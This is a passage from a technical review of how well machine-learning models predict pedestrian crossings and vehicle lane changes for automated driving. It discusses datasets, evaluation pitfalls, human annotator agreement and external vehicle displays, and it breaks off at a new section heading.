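The same researchers looked at 17 cases in which a pedestrian crossed while the car was accelerating. PCPA did best, identifying 7 of them. VMIGI, the most accurate of the five models on PIE overall, identified 5, and the weakest model identified 2. The models did badly even though they had to predict only half a second ahead. They also missed more than half of the 28 people who crossed while the car had a green light. The samples are small, but a warning would be most useful in these cases because the driver has not slowed down.

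GLANCE-LT's results suggest that early braking only partly explains why speed helps prediction. Fewer drivers should have reacted to a pedestrian four seconds before the crossing than one second before it, yet removing speed lowered F1 by about the same amount at both horizons. Speed may also help because it carries information about traffic lights, since a red light can keep a car stationary for much longer than four seconds. With the traffic light as the only cue, the vision-language model had an F1 of 0.53 at four seconds, almost as high as with speed alone.

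A more decisive test would use only windows that end before the driver starts to slow down. It would also separate cars with a green light and a clear road from cars that had another reason to stop. PIE has the necessary speed readings and traffic-light labels, but none of these studies ran this test.

The distinction matters because an automated vehicle chooses its own speed. Suppose it approaches the woman at the kerb at 40 km/h. A model trained on PIE has learned that people rarely cross in front of cars moving that fast, so it gives her a low crossing probability, and the planner keeps the speed at 40 km/h. A human driver might have noticed her and braked, and in the recordings that braking would have helped the model predict correctly.

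Removing speed discards useful information, since pedestrians take it into account when they decide whether to cross. The Leeds and London researchers replaced it with the rate at which the distance between the car and the pedestrian changes. PCPA's accuracy was then 0.84 and its F1 0.76, slightly below the 0.87 and 0.77 they list for the original model. In the exchange experiment, AUC fell by 6.9% instead of 12.8% for pedestrians who crossed in front of a slowing car. The change reduced the models' dependence on the driver's behaviour but did not remove it, because the distance changes mostly through the car's own movement.

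### Hand-labelled boxes

The benchmark's bounding boxes come from human annotators, so its scores don't reflect detection and tracking errors. The boxes can also contain information that the camera image doesn't show. When a parked van hides part of a pedestrian, the PIE annotation still marks where the whole body is, while a detector may find only the visible part or miss the person altogether.

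Body pose is estimated by software, and Lorenzo and colleagues found that 79% of the pose values were missing from the JAAD test data and 31% from the PIE test data. When the Leeds and London researchers shuffled one input at a time between PIE samples, accuracy fell by an average of 9.1% for boxes, 5.1% for speed, 4.7% for the image crop and 1.3% for pose. This ranking partly reflects data quality, because the pose estimates are less reliable than the boxes, which are nearly perfect. The gap between boxes and pose might be smaller if the boxes came from a tracker.

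Human labels have errors too. When Lorenzo and colleagues looked at cases their model got wrong, they found a cyclist included by mistake and a person walking between cars whom the annotators had labelled as not crossing.

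## Accuracy for vehicles on recorded traffic

Most lane-change studies use drones or fixed cameras that record every vehicle's position many times a second, so the models get more complete and precise data than an ego-vehicle's own sensors would provide. On straight motorways, the best models classify more than 99% of moments correctly. However, the scores depend heavily on how researchers define the start of a lane change and how close to it they test.

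### When a lane change begins

*Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* dates a lane change to the moment the vehicle's centre crosses the line. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* uses an earlier moment, when the vehicle is at least 0.2 metres from the centre of its lane and keeps moving in the same direction for at least half a second. The change ends once the whole vehicle is in the new lane and does not move back during the next second.

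Suppose a car starts in the centre of a lane 3.6 metres wide and drifts sideways at 0.6 metres per second. It is 0.2 metres off centre after a third of a second, but its centre reaches the line only after three seconds. A prediction made three seconds before the crossing is therefore made only a third of a second before the car is 0.2 metres off centre. Two studies can both report predictions "three seconds ahead" for tasks of very different difficulty if one counts back from the 0.2-metre offset and the other from the crossing.

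On straight roads, lanes are numbered in order, so the change in lane number gives the direction of a lane change. Near motorway ramps, the numbers may not be consecutive, so *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion* instead uses the vehicle's average sideways speed during the first tenth of a second, which is only two or three frames of data.

Researchers often remove awkward cases as well. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) left out vehicles that changed both left and right within the prediction horizon. This gives every example a clear label, but it removes drivers who weave between lanes, whose movements an automated vehicle would still have to predict.

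### How the test windows change the score

A model looks better when its test windows end closer to the manoeuvre. Suppose a model correctly identifies 99% of lane changes up to 2.5 seconds ahead and 70% of those further ahead. If the test windows end at times spread evenly over the last three seconds before each change, five sixths of them fall in the easier range:

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.99 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.70 = 0.94$$

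If the windows are spread over the last six seconds, only five twelfths of them do:

$$\tfrac{5}{12} \times 0.99 + \tfrac{7}{12} \times 0.70 = 0.82$$

Recall falls by 12 percentage points, although the model has not changed.

*Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* found a similar drop on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Its transformer took two seconds of traffic as input and predicted whether a vehicle would change lanes within three, four, five or six seconds. Half the examples were lane changes. The last two columns below come from the study's counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

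| Change occurs within | Accuracy | Lane changes identified | False alarms among lane keepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 96.7% | 96.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 s | 92.5% | 89.5% | 4.3% |
| 5 s | 87.7% | 85.4% | 9.9% |
| 6 s | 83.9% | 82.6% | 14.8% |

The researchers retrained the network for each row, and the six-second version had about 40% fewer training examples, which may explain part of the drop. But all four versions started to miss lane changes at about the same point, two to three seconds before the crossing. The three-second test contains few windows from earlier than that and many in which the car is already moving towards the line, so the network is partly recognizing a manoeuvre that has begun.

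### STA-LSTM

*Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using LSTMs With Spatial–Temporal Attention Mechanisms* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested STA-LSTM, an early example of attention applied to vehicles, on traffic from two American highways, US-101 and I-80. The model predicts a vehicle's position over the next second from the previous three seconds of traffic, and does not output a lane-change label.

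The model divides the road around the vehicle into a grid of three lanes by 13 cells, each 4.6 metres long. An LSTM processes the path of each vehicle in the grid. Temporal attention condenses each LSTM's 15 states into one list of features, and spatial attention then weights the 39 cells. A final network turns the weighted sum into five future positions.

Lin and colleagues compared the error one second ahead with that of four other models. They do not state the unit.

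| Model | Error after 1 s |
|---|---|
| Constant speed | 1.089 |
| LSTM without neighbours | 0.641 |
| Neighbours, no attention (CS-LSTM) | 0.567 |
| Spatial attention only | 0.564 |
| STA-LSTM | 0.562 |

Including neighbouring vehicles lowered the error by about 12%, while adding attention barely changed it. Lin and colleagues accept this and present the attention weights mainly as a way to explain the predictions. On average, the vehicle's own cell received 72% of the spatial weight for cars and 80% for trucks, and cells behind the vehicle received almost none.

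Lin and colleagues also followed one vehicle on I-80 through two lane changes to the right. The neighbour with the highest weight was usually ahead in the same lane, but the highest weight moved to a vehicle in the lane to its right 3.8 seconds before the first change and 7.6 seconds before the second. This shift would be a useful early sign of a lane change if it were reliable, but two changes by one vehicle are too few to show that it is. They did not count how often the highest weight moved to another lane without a lane change following.

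### Highway results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly use highD and exiD. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* describes highD as about 16.5 hours of traffic on six straight sections, with some 110,500 vehicles. exiD covers 16 hours and 69,172 vehicles at seven German interchanges, where traffic joins and leaves the motorway.

*Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion* reports the strongest recent results on these datasets, and its best model does not use attention. An LSTM summarizes the vehicle's path by reading the sequence in both directions. The model passes this summary and a set of hand-designed measures to LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

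The measures describe how the traffic is changing, such as whether a gap in the next lane is growing or whether moving left would reduce the risk of a collision. One of them estimates when a value $z$ will reach a danger threshold $\theta$ if its recent trend continues:

$$\text{time to threshold} = \frac{z - \theta}{-\text{trend}}$$

If the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away, the distance is shrinking by 5 metres per second and the threshold is 10 metres, the distance will reach the threshold in (30 − 10) / 5 = 4 seconds. A driver in this position has a stronger reason to change lane than one whose distance is steady at 30 metres.

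The researchers trained the models on some recording sites and tested them on others. They report macro F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for left, keep and right:

| Model | highD, 1 s | highD, 3 s | exiD, 1 s | exiD, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on raw paths | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Two-way LSTM on raw paths | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Trees, current values only | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
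| Trees, with trends | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Full model | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

On highD, these differences are much smaller in accuracy because few windows precede a lane change. At three seconds, the transformer's accuracy was 0.986 and the full model's was 0.992. If 97% of the windows were lane keeping, a model that always predicted lane keeping would have an accuracy of 0.97 but a macro F1 of only 0.33.

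The transformer did better than the LSTM at one second but worse at two and three, and it did worse than the decision trees in every test. The trees received measures such as gaps and time to collision, while the transformer had to learn any such relations from raw paths. The result shows that well-chosen inputs can matter more than the type of network. It does not show that attention is useless for predicting lane changes, and a fairer test would give the transformer the same measures.

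Given the same inputs, transformers are at best slightly more accurate than other networks. In *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, the best transformer design was 83.9% accurate for lane changes up to six seconds ahead, using a two-second observation window. The best convolutional network, which applies small filters along the sequence, reached 81.4% and the best LSTM 78.5%. For lane changes within three seconds, the convolutional network was slightly ahead, with 97.0% against the transformer's 96.7%.

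### Germany and Hong Kong

All these scores come from German motorways. De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025), in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, tested whether a model trained in one country works in another. They used exiD and a similar drone dataset from Hong Kong, which covers 99,842 vehicles at five sites. They mirrored the Hong Kong paths because traffic there drives on the left. The transformer took one second of positions as input and predicted lane changes within the next four seconds.

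| Training data | Accuracy on exiD | Accuracy on Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| exiD | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Hong Kong | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 86.3% | 76.0% |

Accuracy drops from 85.4% to 71.9% when the German model is tested in Hong Kong, a result De Cristofaro and colleagues emphasize. Most of this drop occurs because the Hong Kong data are harder to predict, even for a model trained on them. On the same test data, whether German or Hong Kong, a model trained in the other country scores about four points lower than one trained in the same country. The researchers do not report separating training and test data by recording site, so the models may have had an advantage on roads in their training data. Some of the four points could therefore reflect unfamiliar roads instead of differences between German and Hong Kong drivers.

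When they kept only vehicles travelling at 20 to 30 metres per second, the loss in accuracy rose to seven points on exiD but fell to less than one in Hong Kong. Differences in average speed therefore do not fully explain the loss. Training on both datasets removed it, but also doubled the amount of training data.

### Candidate goals in Motion Transformer

A label of left, keep or right leaves out much of what a planner needs, such as how fast the other car will be moving when it reaches the new lane. Fang and colleagues also point out that existing intention labels neglect safety-critical actions such as braking. Large motion-forecasting models avoid fixed labels by predicting several possible paths, each with a probability.

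*Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the most influential of these models. Before training, a clustering program sorts the endpoints of recorded paths into 64 groups. The centre of each group becomes an intention point, a place where a road user might be at the end of the forecast. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists each have their own set of points.

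The model turns each goal point into a query, which uses attention to collect information about nearby road users and the map. The model then predicts a path and a probability for that goal. The next layer corrects the path using the parts of the map closest to it, and this repeats over several layers. The path to a goal straight ahead can therefore bend with the road or stop short of a queue of vehicles.

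For the car drifting towards the ego-vehicle's lane on the city street, the main goals might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Position after eight seconds | Probability |
|---|---|
| Left-hand lane, 80 m ahead | 0.40 |
| Left-hand lane, 40 m ahead | 0.15 |
| Right-hand lane, 75 m ahead | 0.35 |
| Right-hand lane, 35 m ahead | 0.10 |

Adding the probabilities for each lane gives 0.55 for keeping the lane and 0.45 for moving right, so a three-way classifier would output "keep". The list of goals also includes a 10% chance that the car will move in front of the ego-vehicle and slow down, the most dangerous of the four outcomes.

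### Displacement error and miss rate

Models that predict paths need different measures from models that predict labels. Displacement error is the distance in metres between the predicted and the true position. The average displacement error is the mean of this distance over all moments of the forecast, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last moment. If a path is 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres off at four successive moments, its average error is 1.5 metres and its final error is 3 metres.

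On Waymo's benchmark, also used for Wayformer, each of a model's six paths comes with a likelihood, as *MotionLM* (2023) explains. The displacement errors are those of the closest path:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}^k_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert \hat{y}^k_T - y_T \rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}^k_t$ is the predicted position on path $k$ at time $t$, and $y_t$ is the true position. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the six paths comes within a set distance of the true position.

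For Motion Transformer, *ControlMTR* (2024) lists an average displacement error of 0.605 metres, a final error of 1.22 metres and a miss rate of 0.135, which means that all six paths were too far off in about one case in seven. Wayformer's average error is lower, at 0.545 metres, but Motion Transformer ranked first on the benchmark in May 2022 by mean average precision, which also takes the predicted probabilities into account.

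Displacement errors ignore those probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the drifting car staying in its lane and 2% to a path that moves right. If the car follows the second path, the model gets a low displacement error, but a planner that relied on the 90% would be unprepared. A low displacement error therefore shows only that one of the predicted paths was close to the actual one, while a planner also needs to know how likely each path is.

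### Intersections the model has not seen

A fixed set of labels is even less suitable at intersections. If two roads leave an intersection on the left, "turn left" does not identify which one the driver will take. In *Open-set Intersection Intention Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) instead match the vehicle to the exits on a map of that intersection. They call the problem open-set because the possible answers change from one intersection to the next.

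The map also contains virtual lanes, which are lines through the intersection that connect its entrances to its exits. For each lane, the model calculates how far along the lane the vehicle is, how far it is to the side, and its angle to the lane. It makes similar measurements for each exit. The same GRU processes the history of every lane, and a second GRU processes the history of every exit, so the model can handle any number of lanes and exits.

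Attention then works at two levels. Lane-level attention scores each lane, using information about the exit it leads to, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities $\alpha_i$. Exit-level attention combines the states $h_i$ of the lanes leading to exit $j$ and uses the result to score that exit:

$$P_j = \sum_{i \in \text{lanes to } j} \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \beta_j = \text{softmax}_j\big(\text{MLP}([h_j ; P_j])\big)$$

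MLP is a small network, $h_j$ is the state of the exit, and $\beta_j$ is the probability that the driver will take it. These attention weights are the model's predictions, and training compares them with the correct lane and exit. The dispute over whether attention explains a prediction therefore does not apply to them.

Li and colleagues trained the model only on simulated paths, generated from maps of 77 intersections in Shanghai's Pudong district. They then tested it on 6,346 recorded vehicle paths at 98 intersections in the same district, where annotators had marked the correct exit by hand. The model chose the correct exit in 95.9% of frames overall, and in 95.1% at the 47 intersections that were not in the training set. At those 47 intersections, its accuracy was 95.2% on straight paths and 94.7% on curved ones.

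This is good evidence that matching vehicles to a map works on new layouts, at least within one district. It is weaker evidence of early prediction, because the score counts every frame of paths that last about five seconds on average, including frames near the end of a turn, when the vehicle is already pointing at its exit. About 80% of the recorded paths were also straight, so always choosing the exit straight ahead would be right roughly 80% of the time. Scores at fixed times before the vehicle starts to turn would be more useful to a planner.

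### Maps, traffic rules and turn signals

To measure how much the lane-level map contributes, Li and colleagues also tested a version that used only the positions of the exits. It was right in 92% of frames on straight paths and 78.5% on curved ones, compared with 97.1% and 92% for the full model. Lanes help most on curved paths, probably because a vehicle in the middle of a turn may not yet be pointing at its exit but is already following a lane that leads there.

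Maps can also improve the candidate goals in Motion Transformer. Its 64 points are the same in every scene, so some lie in buildings or on the wrong side of the road. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (Demmler, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with points based on the map and traffic rules. The program finds the vehicle's lane and marks every position the vehicle could legally reach within eight seconds, including by permitted lane changes, though it allows speeds up to 15 miles per hour above the limit, the largest violation in the data. It then reduces these positions to 64 points.

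Demmler and colleagues report more accurate predictions for vehicles, especially over long horizons and for legal manoeuvres. Predictions for pedestrians and cyclists also improved, although their points had not changed. This could be due to better training of the shared network or to chance differences between runs, which might also explain part of the improvement for vehicles.

Rules can make a model worse at predicting drivers who break them. If a driver makes an illegal U-turn, none of the legal goals will be near the vehicle's final position. Demmler and colleagues therefore also tested a mixture of the map-based points and the original ones, with three times as much weight on the map-based points. The exact ratio hardly matters, since changing it to one or five altered the final error at eight seconds, which was about 3 metres, by no more than 5 millimetres.

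Turn signals are an obvious clue to intention, but none of these studies tests how much they improve predictions. Fang and colleagues list 19 types of annotation across 17 intention datasets, and turn signals are not listed separately. Signals should help most when a driver is still waiting for a gap, but the usual labels count such a driver as keeping the lane, which would hide some of the benefit.

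### Comparison with pedestrians

Lane-change scores are often higher than crossing scores, but this does not show that vehicles are easier to predict. Lane-change models receive precise positions measured from above, while crossing models mostly use video from a moving car. The tests also differ in their classes, share of positive cases and time to event.

Motion-forecasting benchmarks test predictions for vehicles and pedestrians on the same recordings, but errors in metres are hard to compare between the two. In eight seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 11 metres, while a car at 40 km/h covers 89. An error of 2 metres is 2% of the car's path but 18% of the pedestrian's, and it could put the pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb.

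*Attention-aware Social Graph Transformer Networks for Stochastic Trajectory Prediction* (2023) found that attention improved forecasts more for vehicles than for pedestrians, especially when the model kept only the strongest connections between road users. The paper suggests that highway drivers concentrate on a few specific things around them, while pedestrians have to keep track of more complex social interactions. The difference in improvement doesn't show which group is harder to predict.

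## Human observers and situational awareness

Human drivers make the same kind of predictions as these models, and psychologists study that ability as part of situational awareness. The intention labels in PIE and PSI also come from people's judgements.

### Endsley's three levels

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situational awareness as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A driver perceives a woman at the kerb, understands that she is waiting to cross, and projects that she will step out after the next car. Detection and tracking correspond to perception. Predicting whether she will cross is projection, because it concerns a future event, while estimating what she wants now is closer to understanding.

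Researchers can measure people's awareness by freezing a driving simulation, hiding the scene and asking questions about it. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Its questions can cover all three levels of awareness, for example where the pedestrians were, what they were doing and what they would do next.

In *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021) used this technique with 44 drivers, who steered along with recorded drives. The video stopped eight times, and each time the drivers saw the same street without its vehicles and pedestrians. They had to match the missing road users to numbered positions. Only about 44% of their 1,232 answers about 28 road users showed awareness.

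Looking at a road user was a poor sign of being aware of it. One rule counted drivers as aware if their gaze had stayed within 2.5 degrees of the road user for 120 milliseconds. It was right 54.9% of the time, slightly less often than always answering "not aware" (55.8%). Other thresholds would work better, since the rule's AUC was about 0.71. The best model also used properties of the road user, such as its contrast with the background, and a rough limit on short-term memory. It was right 72.4% of the time. The questions were only about location, so the results provide little evidence about projection.

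Papers on automated vehicles usually infer better awareness from better prediction scores. Rasouli and colleagues, for example, call algorithms that predict crossing "ideal for providing situational awareness" but don't measure awareness. Wang and colleagues use the term for a module in their planner. A higher score shows that predictions are more often right for pedestrians whom annotators have already found. It does not show that the vehicle would have noticed those pedestrians, or that a driver who sees the prediction on a screen would know more about the road. A freeze test could check the driver's knowledge by comparing drivers with and without the screen.

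### The experiment behind PIE's labels

Rasouli and colleagues showed PIE's raters clips of about three seconds, with a red arrow marking the pedestrian to judge. When the car was moving, the clips ended 1.5 to 3 seconds before the event. Five people watched all 1,842 clips in a laboratory. More than 700 others, recruited online in Canada and the United States, watched sets of ten clips, adding ten answers per clip.

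Agreement looked very high. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. But these figures describe the average of five or ten answers, and an average is more reliable than a single answer. If $R_k$ is the reliability of an average of $k$ answers, the reliability of one answer is

$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)R_k}$$

This gives 0.87 for one person in the laboratory and 0.57 for one person online. A driver has to rely on a single judgement, so the lower figures are more relevant to driving. People had the most trouble with pedestrians distracted by, for example, a phone, and with those standing near bus stops.

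The raters saw an intention to cross in all but two of the 514 people who went on to cross, according to the 2019 paper, whose count differs slightly from the current one. Rasouli and colleagues find this reassuring for safety. However, a driver who braked for everyone the raters thought wanted to cross would usually brake unnecessarily, since most of those people did not cross in front of the car.

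Models reproduce these judgements poorly. Rasouli and colleagues' own model had an accuracy of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.87. If the test clips had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, always answering "wants to cross" would give 0.77 and 0.87. Rasouli and Kotseruba later divided the labels into no intention, unsure and intention, and retrained four models. Their accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.76, while always answering "intention" would give 0.75. Their AUC was between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 when the same models predicted whether pedestrians would cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the task and to noise in the human judgements.

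### Changing intentions in PSI

PIE gives each pedestrian one intention label, so it cannot show when a pedestrian changes their mind. For *PSI*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked people to mark intention frame by frame. They also narrowed the question to whether the pedestrian intends to cross in front of the ego-vehicle before it arrives.

The 196 videos come from a study that recorded 110 ordinary drivers for a year. Each video lasts 15 seconds and includes a moment when the car and the pedestrian would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction. The 74 annotators were licensed drivers aged 19 to 77, and between 9 and 24 of them watched each video. They chose "cross", "not cross" or "not sure", and explained why in writing whenever their estimate changed.

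Jing and colleagues measure disagreement as the share of annotators who did not choose the most popular answer. If 9 of 20 annotators choose "cross", 6 "not cross" and 5 "not sure", disagreement is 55%. In over 58% of scenes, average disagreement was below 20%. But in more than 30% of them, at least one moment had no majority answer. These moments may matter most for a planner, and a single yes-or-no label would not show them.

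It is less clear how often the annotators changed their minds. Jing and colleagues report an average of 1.2 segments per annotator and video, which would mean that most annotators kept the same estimate throughout a video. But the paper also counts equal numbers of boundaries and segments, so the figure could instead mean that each annotator changed their estimate about once per video.

Their own model predicted the annotators' judgement half a second into a clip with 60.3% accuracy. Giving less weight to disputed cases in training raised this to 61.7%, and training the model to generate the written reasons as well raised it to 63.1%. The average of the "cross" and "not cross" accuracies rose by only 0.3 points in total, so most of the gain came from the more common class.

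In a later revision of the paper, Jing and colleagues gave still frames and the annotators' instructions to general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them had trouble telling which way the pedestrian was moving. In one example, the annotators noticed a pedestrian making eye contact with the driver and gesturing. The comparison uses selected examples and gives no overall score, and the annotators had an advantage because they saw video.

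*Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) adds written reasons to PIE as well and reports an agreement of 0.98. Its annotators could replay each video as often as they liked, which a driver cannot do.

### A 2026 model trained on PSI

In March 2026, Ashayer and colleagues reported much higher scores on PSI 1.0, a release with 110 videos. Their model had an accuracy of 0.88 and an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.83 and 0.86 for the best earlier model they list. It uses a small transformer to combine four groups of features: the pedestrian's attention, the pedestrian's position, the traffic situation, and products of features from those three groups.

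Some of these features come from the annotators' written explanations. The program extracts signs of gaze and hesitation from the text, and the situation group also includes a numerical summary of the text. If an annotator wrote that the woman "is letting the car pass", the model receives the reason for the label it has to predict. A car on the road would have no such text. Removing the situation group lowered AUC from 0.94 to 0.79, but that group also contains traffic data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the text. Testing a version without any text would better show how the model might perform in a car.

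The model's accuracy was 0.73 and its AUC was 0.79 on PSI 2.0, which has 204 videos. The model also measures how unfamiliar each case is compared with the training data. This measure was 2,330 in one crowded scene without written explanations and 11 in an easy scene. Leaving out the least familiar fifth of cases raised accuracy on PSI 2.0 by 4.4 percentage points. A vehicle could slow down in unfamiliar cases, but it would still have to make some decision.

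The calibration results contain an error. On PSI 1.0, Ashayer and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.36 for the crossing probability and a Brier score of 0.093. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and the calibration error can't exceed the square root of that score, about 0.30. They may have compared crossing probabilities with the share of correct predictions instead of the share of pedestrians who crossed.

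### People and general-purpose models at night

*NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) directly compares people and models on 115 night-time clips from six cities. Each clip shows two seconds of video, ending when the pedestrian either starts to cross or does not. Five licensed drivers, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged every clip.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
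| People (average of five) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Always "not crossing" | 0.72 | – | 0 | 0 |

People missed about one crosser in seven, while ChatGPT missed one in three. The sample had only 32 crossers, so the exact gap is uncertain. On the 20 clips from Tokyo, ChatGPT made no errors, while people were right 87% of the time. The clips ended just as the crossing began, so the human scores do not measure how well people predict one or two seconds ahead. Takken and You did not test any specialized crossing models, so their results do not show whether those models do better or worse than people.

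### The cues people use

**Head and body direction** has the best support. In Vinkestijn and You's comparison, crossers were about twice as likely as non-crossers to face the road four seconds ahead. Drivers also respond to this direction. In *Context-dependent modulation of spatial attention*, participants reacted to roadside targets while driving. A cue to the correct side sped up their reactions by 64 milliseconds when the target was a pedestrian facing the road, and by 37 milliseconds when the pedestrian faced away from it. With a lamp post as the target, there was practically no difference. This shows that drivers prioritize people who face the road, but not that they predict those people's actions correctly.

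Waiting is more ambiguous. According to *Visual attention and its intimate links to spatial cognition*, people who stand beyond the kerb often signal to approaching traffic that they want to cross. Standing is a much weaker sign by itself, since a person may be waiting for a bus or a friend. In Rasouli and Kotseruba's test data, 78% of the samples labelled "unsure" showed people who were mainly standing.

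**Gaps in traffic** affect whether a pedestrian acts on an intention. *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival* cites earlier studies in which crossing decisions closely followed a vehicle's time-to-arrival, although its speed and distance biased people's estimates of that time. A car 33 metres away at 40 km/h and a car 17 metres away at 20 km/h both arrive in about three seconds. A pedestrian who judges mainly by distance might cross in front of the first and wait for the second. An observer who knows only the time gap would make the same prediction for both cars and be wrong about one.

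The evidence on eye contact is weaker. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, write that pedestrians often make eye contact with drivers or wait for a signal before crossing, to be sure the driver has seen them. Participants in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* also said they consider communication with the driver. But people's accounts of their own behaviour can be wrong, and a focus group cannot show how often eye contact changes a decision.

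PSI's written reasons have a similar limitation, because they record what annotators believed influenced them. Blurring pedestrians' heads in half the clips would show how much observers rely on head direction, but neither the PIE nor the PSI experiment included such a condition.

### Displays that respond to intention

An automated car may have no driver for pedestrians to make eye contact with, so some researchers put a display on the outside. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, tested a display that turns on only when there seems to be a misunderstanding between the car and the pedestrian.

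Their method starts with the acceleration that would bring the pedestrian to the point where their paths cross at the same time as the car:

$$a = \frac{2(d - vT)}{T^2}$$

Here $d$ is the pedestrian's distance from that point, $v$ is their speed and $T$ is the time until the car gets there. Suppose the woman is 3 metres away and walking at 1.2 metres per second. If the car arrives in 2 seconds, $a$ is 0.3 metres per second squared. She would have to speed up to arrive at the same time as the car, which suggests she will let it pass. If the car needs 4 seconds, $a$ is about −0.2, which suggests she will go first.

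Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the two parts of this formula, using 275 recorded encounters, and a second classifier for the car's side. The display turns on when both parties seem likely to wait or both seem likely to go. It then shows "WALK" or "DON'T WALK", depending on what the car is going to do.

In virtual reality, 32 participants crossed a road with no display, with a display that turned on when the car was 25 metres away, and with the intention-based display. In the first scenario, the car approached at 7 metres per second, started braking at 15 metres and stopped for the pedestrian.

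| | No display | Display at 25 m | Intention-based display |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the car to start of crossing | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Total time looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Self-rated safety (0–10) | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Self-rated attention to surroundings (0–10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

Both displays helped people start sooner. The intention-based display saved about 0.6 seconds more than the other, but this difference is only 1.2 standard errors if the conditions are treated as independent groups, as they are in Sun and colleagues' pairwise tests. A paired test would have suited the design better, since every participant tried all three conditions.

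The intention-based display also turned on in every trial of this scenario, so the estimate of intention affected only its timing. The fixed display showed "WALK" 10 metres before the car began to brake, which may have made the message hard to believe. Comparing the intention-based display with a fixed one that turned on at 15 metres would have shown whether estimating intention adds anything.

In the second scenario, the car did not stop, and the intention-based display turned on in 17 of 32 trials. Pedestrians began to stop 2.2 seconds after first looking at the car, compared with about 3 seconds in the other two conditions. The effect on safety was mixed. Sun and colleagues measured the gap between when the pedestrian and a vehicle would reach the same point. For a second car in the opposite lane, this gap averaged 3.3 seconds with the intention-based display and 2.9 seconds with the fixed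 one. For the automated car, the gap was significantly smaller with the intention-based display. Fewer messages may have left pedestrians more attention for other traffic but given them less warning that the automated car would not stop.

An external display helps pedestrians less when the car's movement is already easy to read. In *Effect of vehicle external acceleration signal light on pedestrian-vehicle interaction*, pedestrians recognized braking 94% of the time without a special light and 97% with one. For acceleration, the light raised recognition from 67% to 100%. The light showed only what the vehicle was doing and did not depend on any estimate of the pedestrian's intention.

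idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) describes trials with an automated shuttle in Chemnitz in July and August 2026. Preliminary results show that how the shuttle braked and where it stopped substantially affected how pedestrians experienced the encounter. In a related study, whether people encountered the shuttle in automated, manual or remote-controlled mode made no significant difference.

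### When the vehicle changes the intention

Rasouli and Kotseruba argue that other road users have little effect on a pedestrian's intention. Somebody who wants to reach a shop across the road still wants to while a car goes past. They report that one model's mean average precision for intention stayed between 0.43 and 0.51 at all ego-vehicle speeds. For crossing, it fell from 0.95 when the vehicle was stationary to 0.16 at 30 km/h or more.

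Much of that fall would occur even if the predictions were guesses, because the average precision of guessing equals the share of pedestrians who cross, which drops from 79% to 4% over the same range of speeds. The steady scores for intention are also weak evidence, since PIE gives each pedestrian a single label that cannot change when the car slows down.

Under PSI's definition, intention can change with every movement of the ego-vehicle. While the vehicle approaches at 40 km/h, annotators would probably mark the woman at the kerb as "not cross". If it brakes, they might switch to "cross", although she has wanted to reach the other side all along. This definition is more useful to a planner, which has to decide whether to brake.

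A display can also influence whether the woman crosses. Suppose a model gives her a crossing probability of 0.2, and the car then brakes and shows "WALK". If she crosses, the prediction looks wrong, but it may have been a good estimate of what she would have done if the car had kept going. The planner needs a separate probability for each of its options, perhaps 0.1 if the car keeps its speed and 0.9 if it brakes and shows the message. Virtual reality can record her response to both options, while a road recording captures only one. In Sun and colleagues' virtual reality experiment, for example, the same people met a car that stopped and a car that did not.

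## From prediction to driving decision

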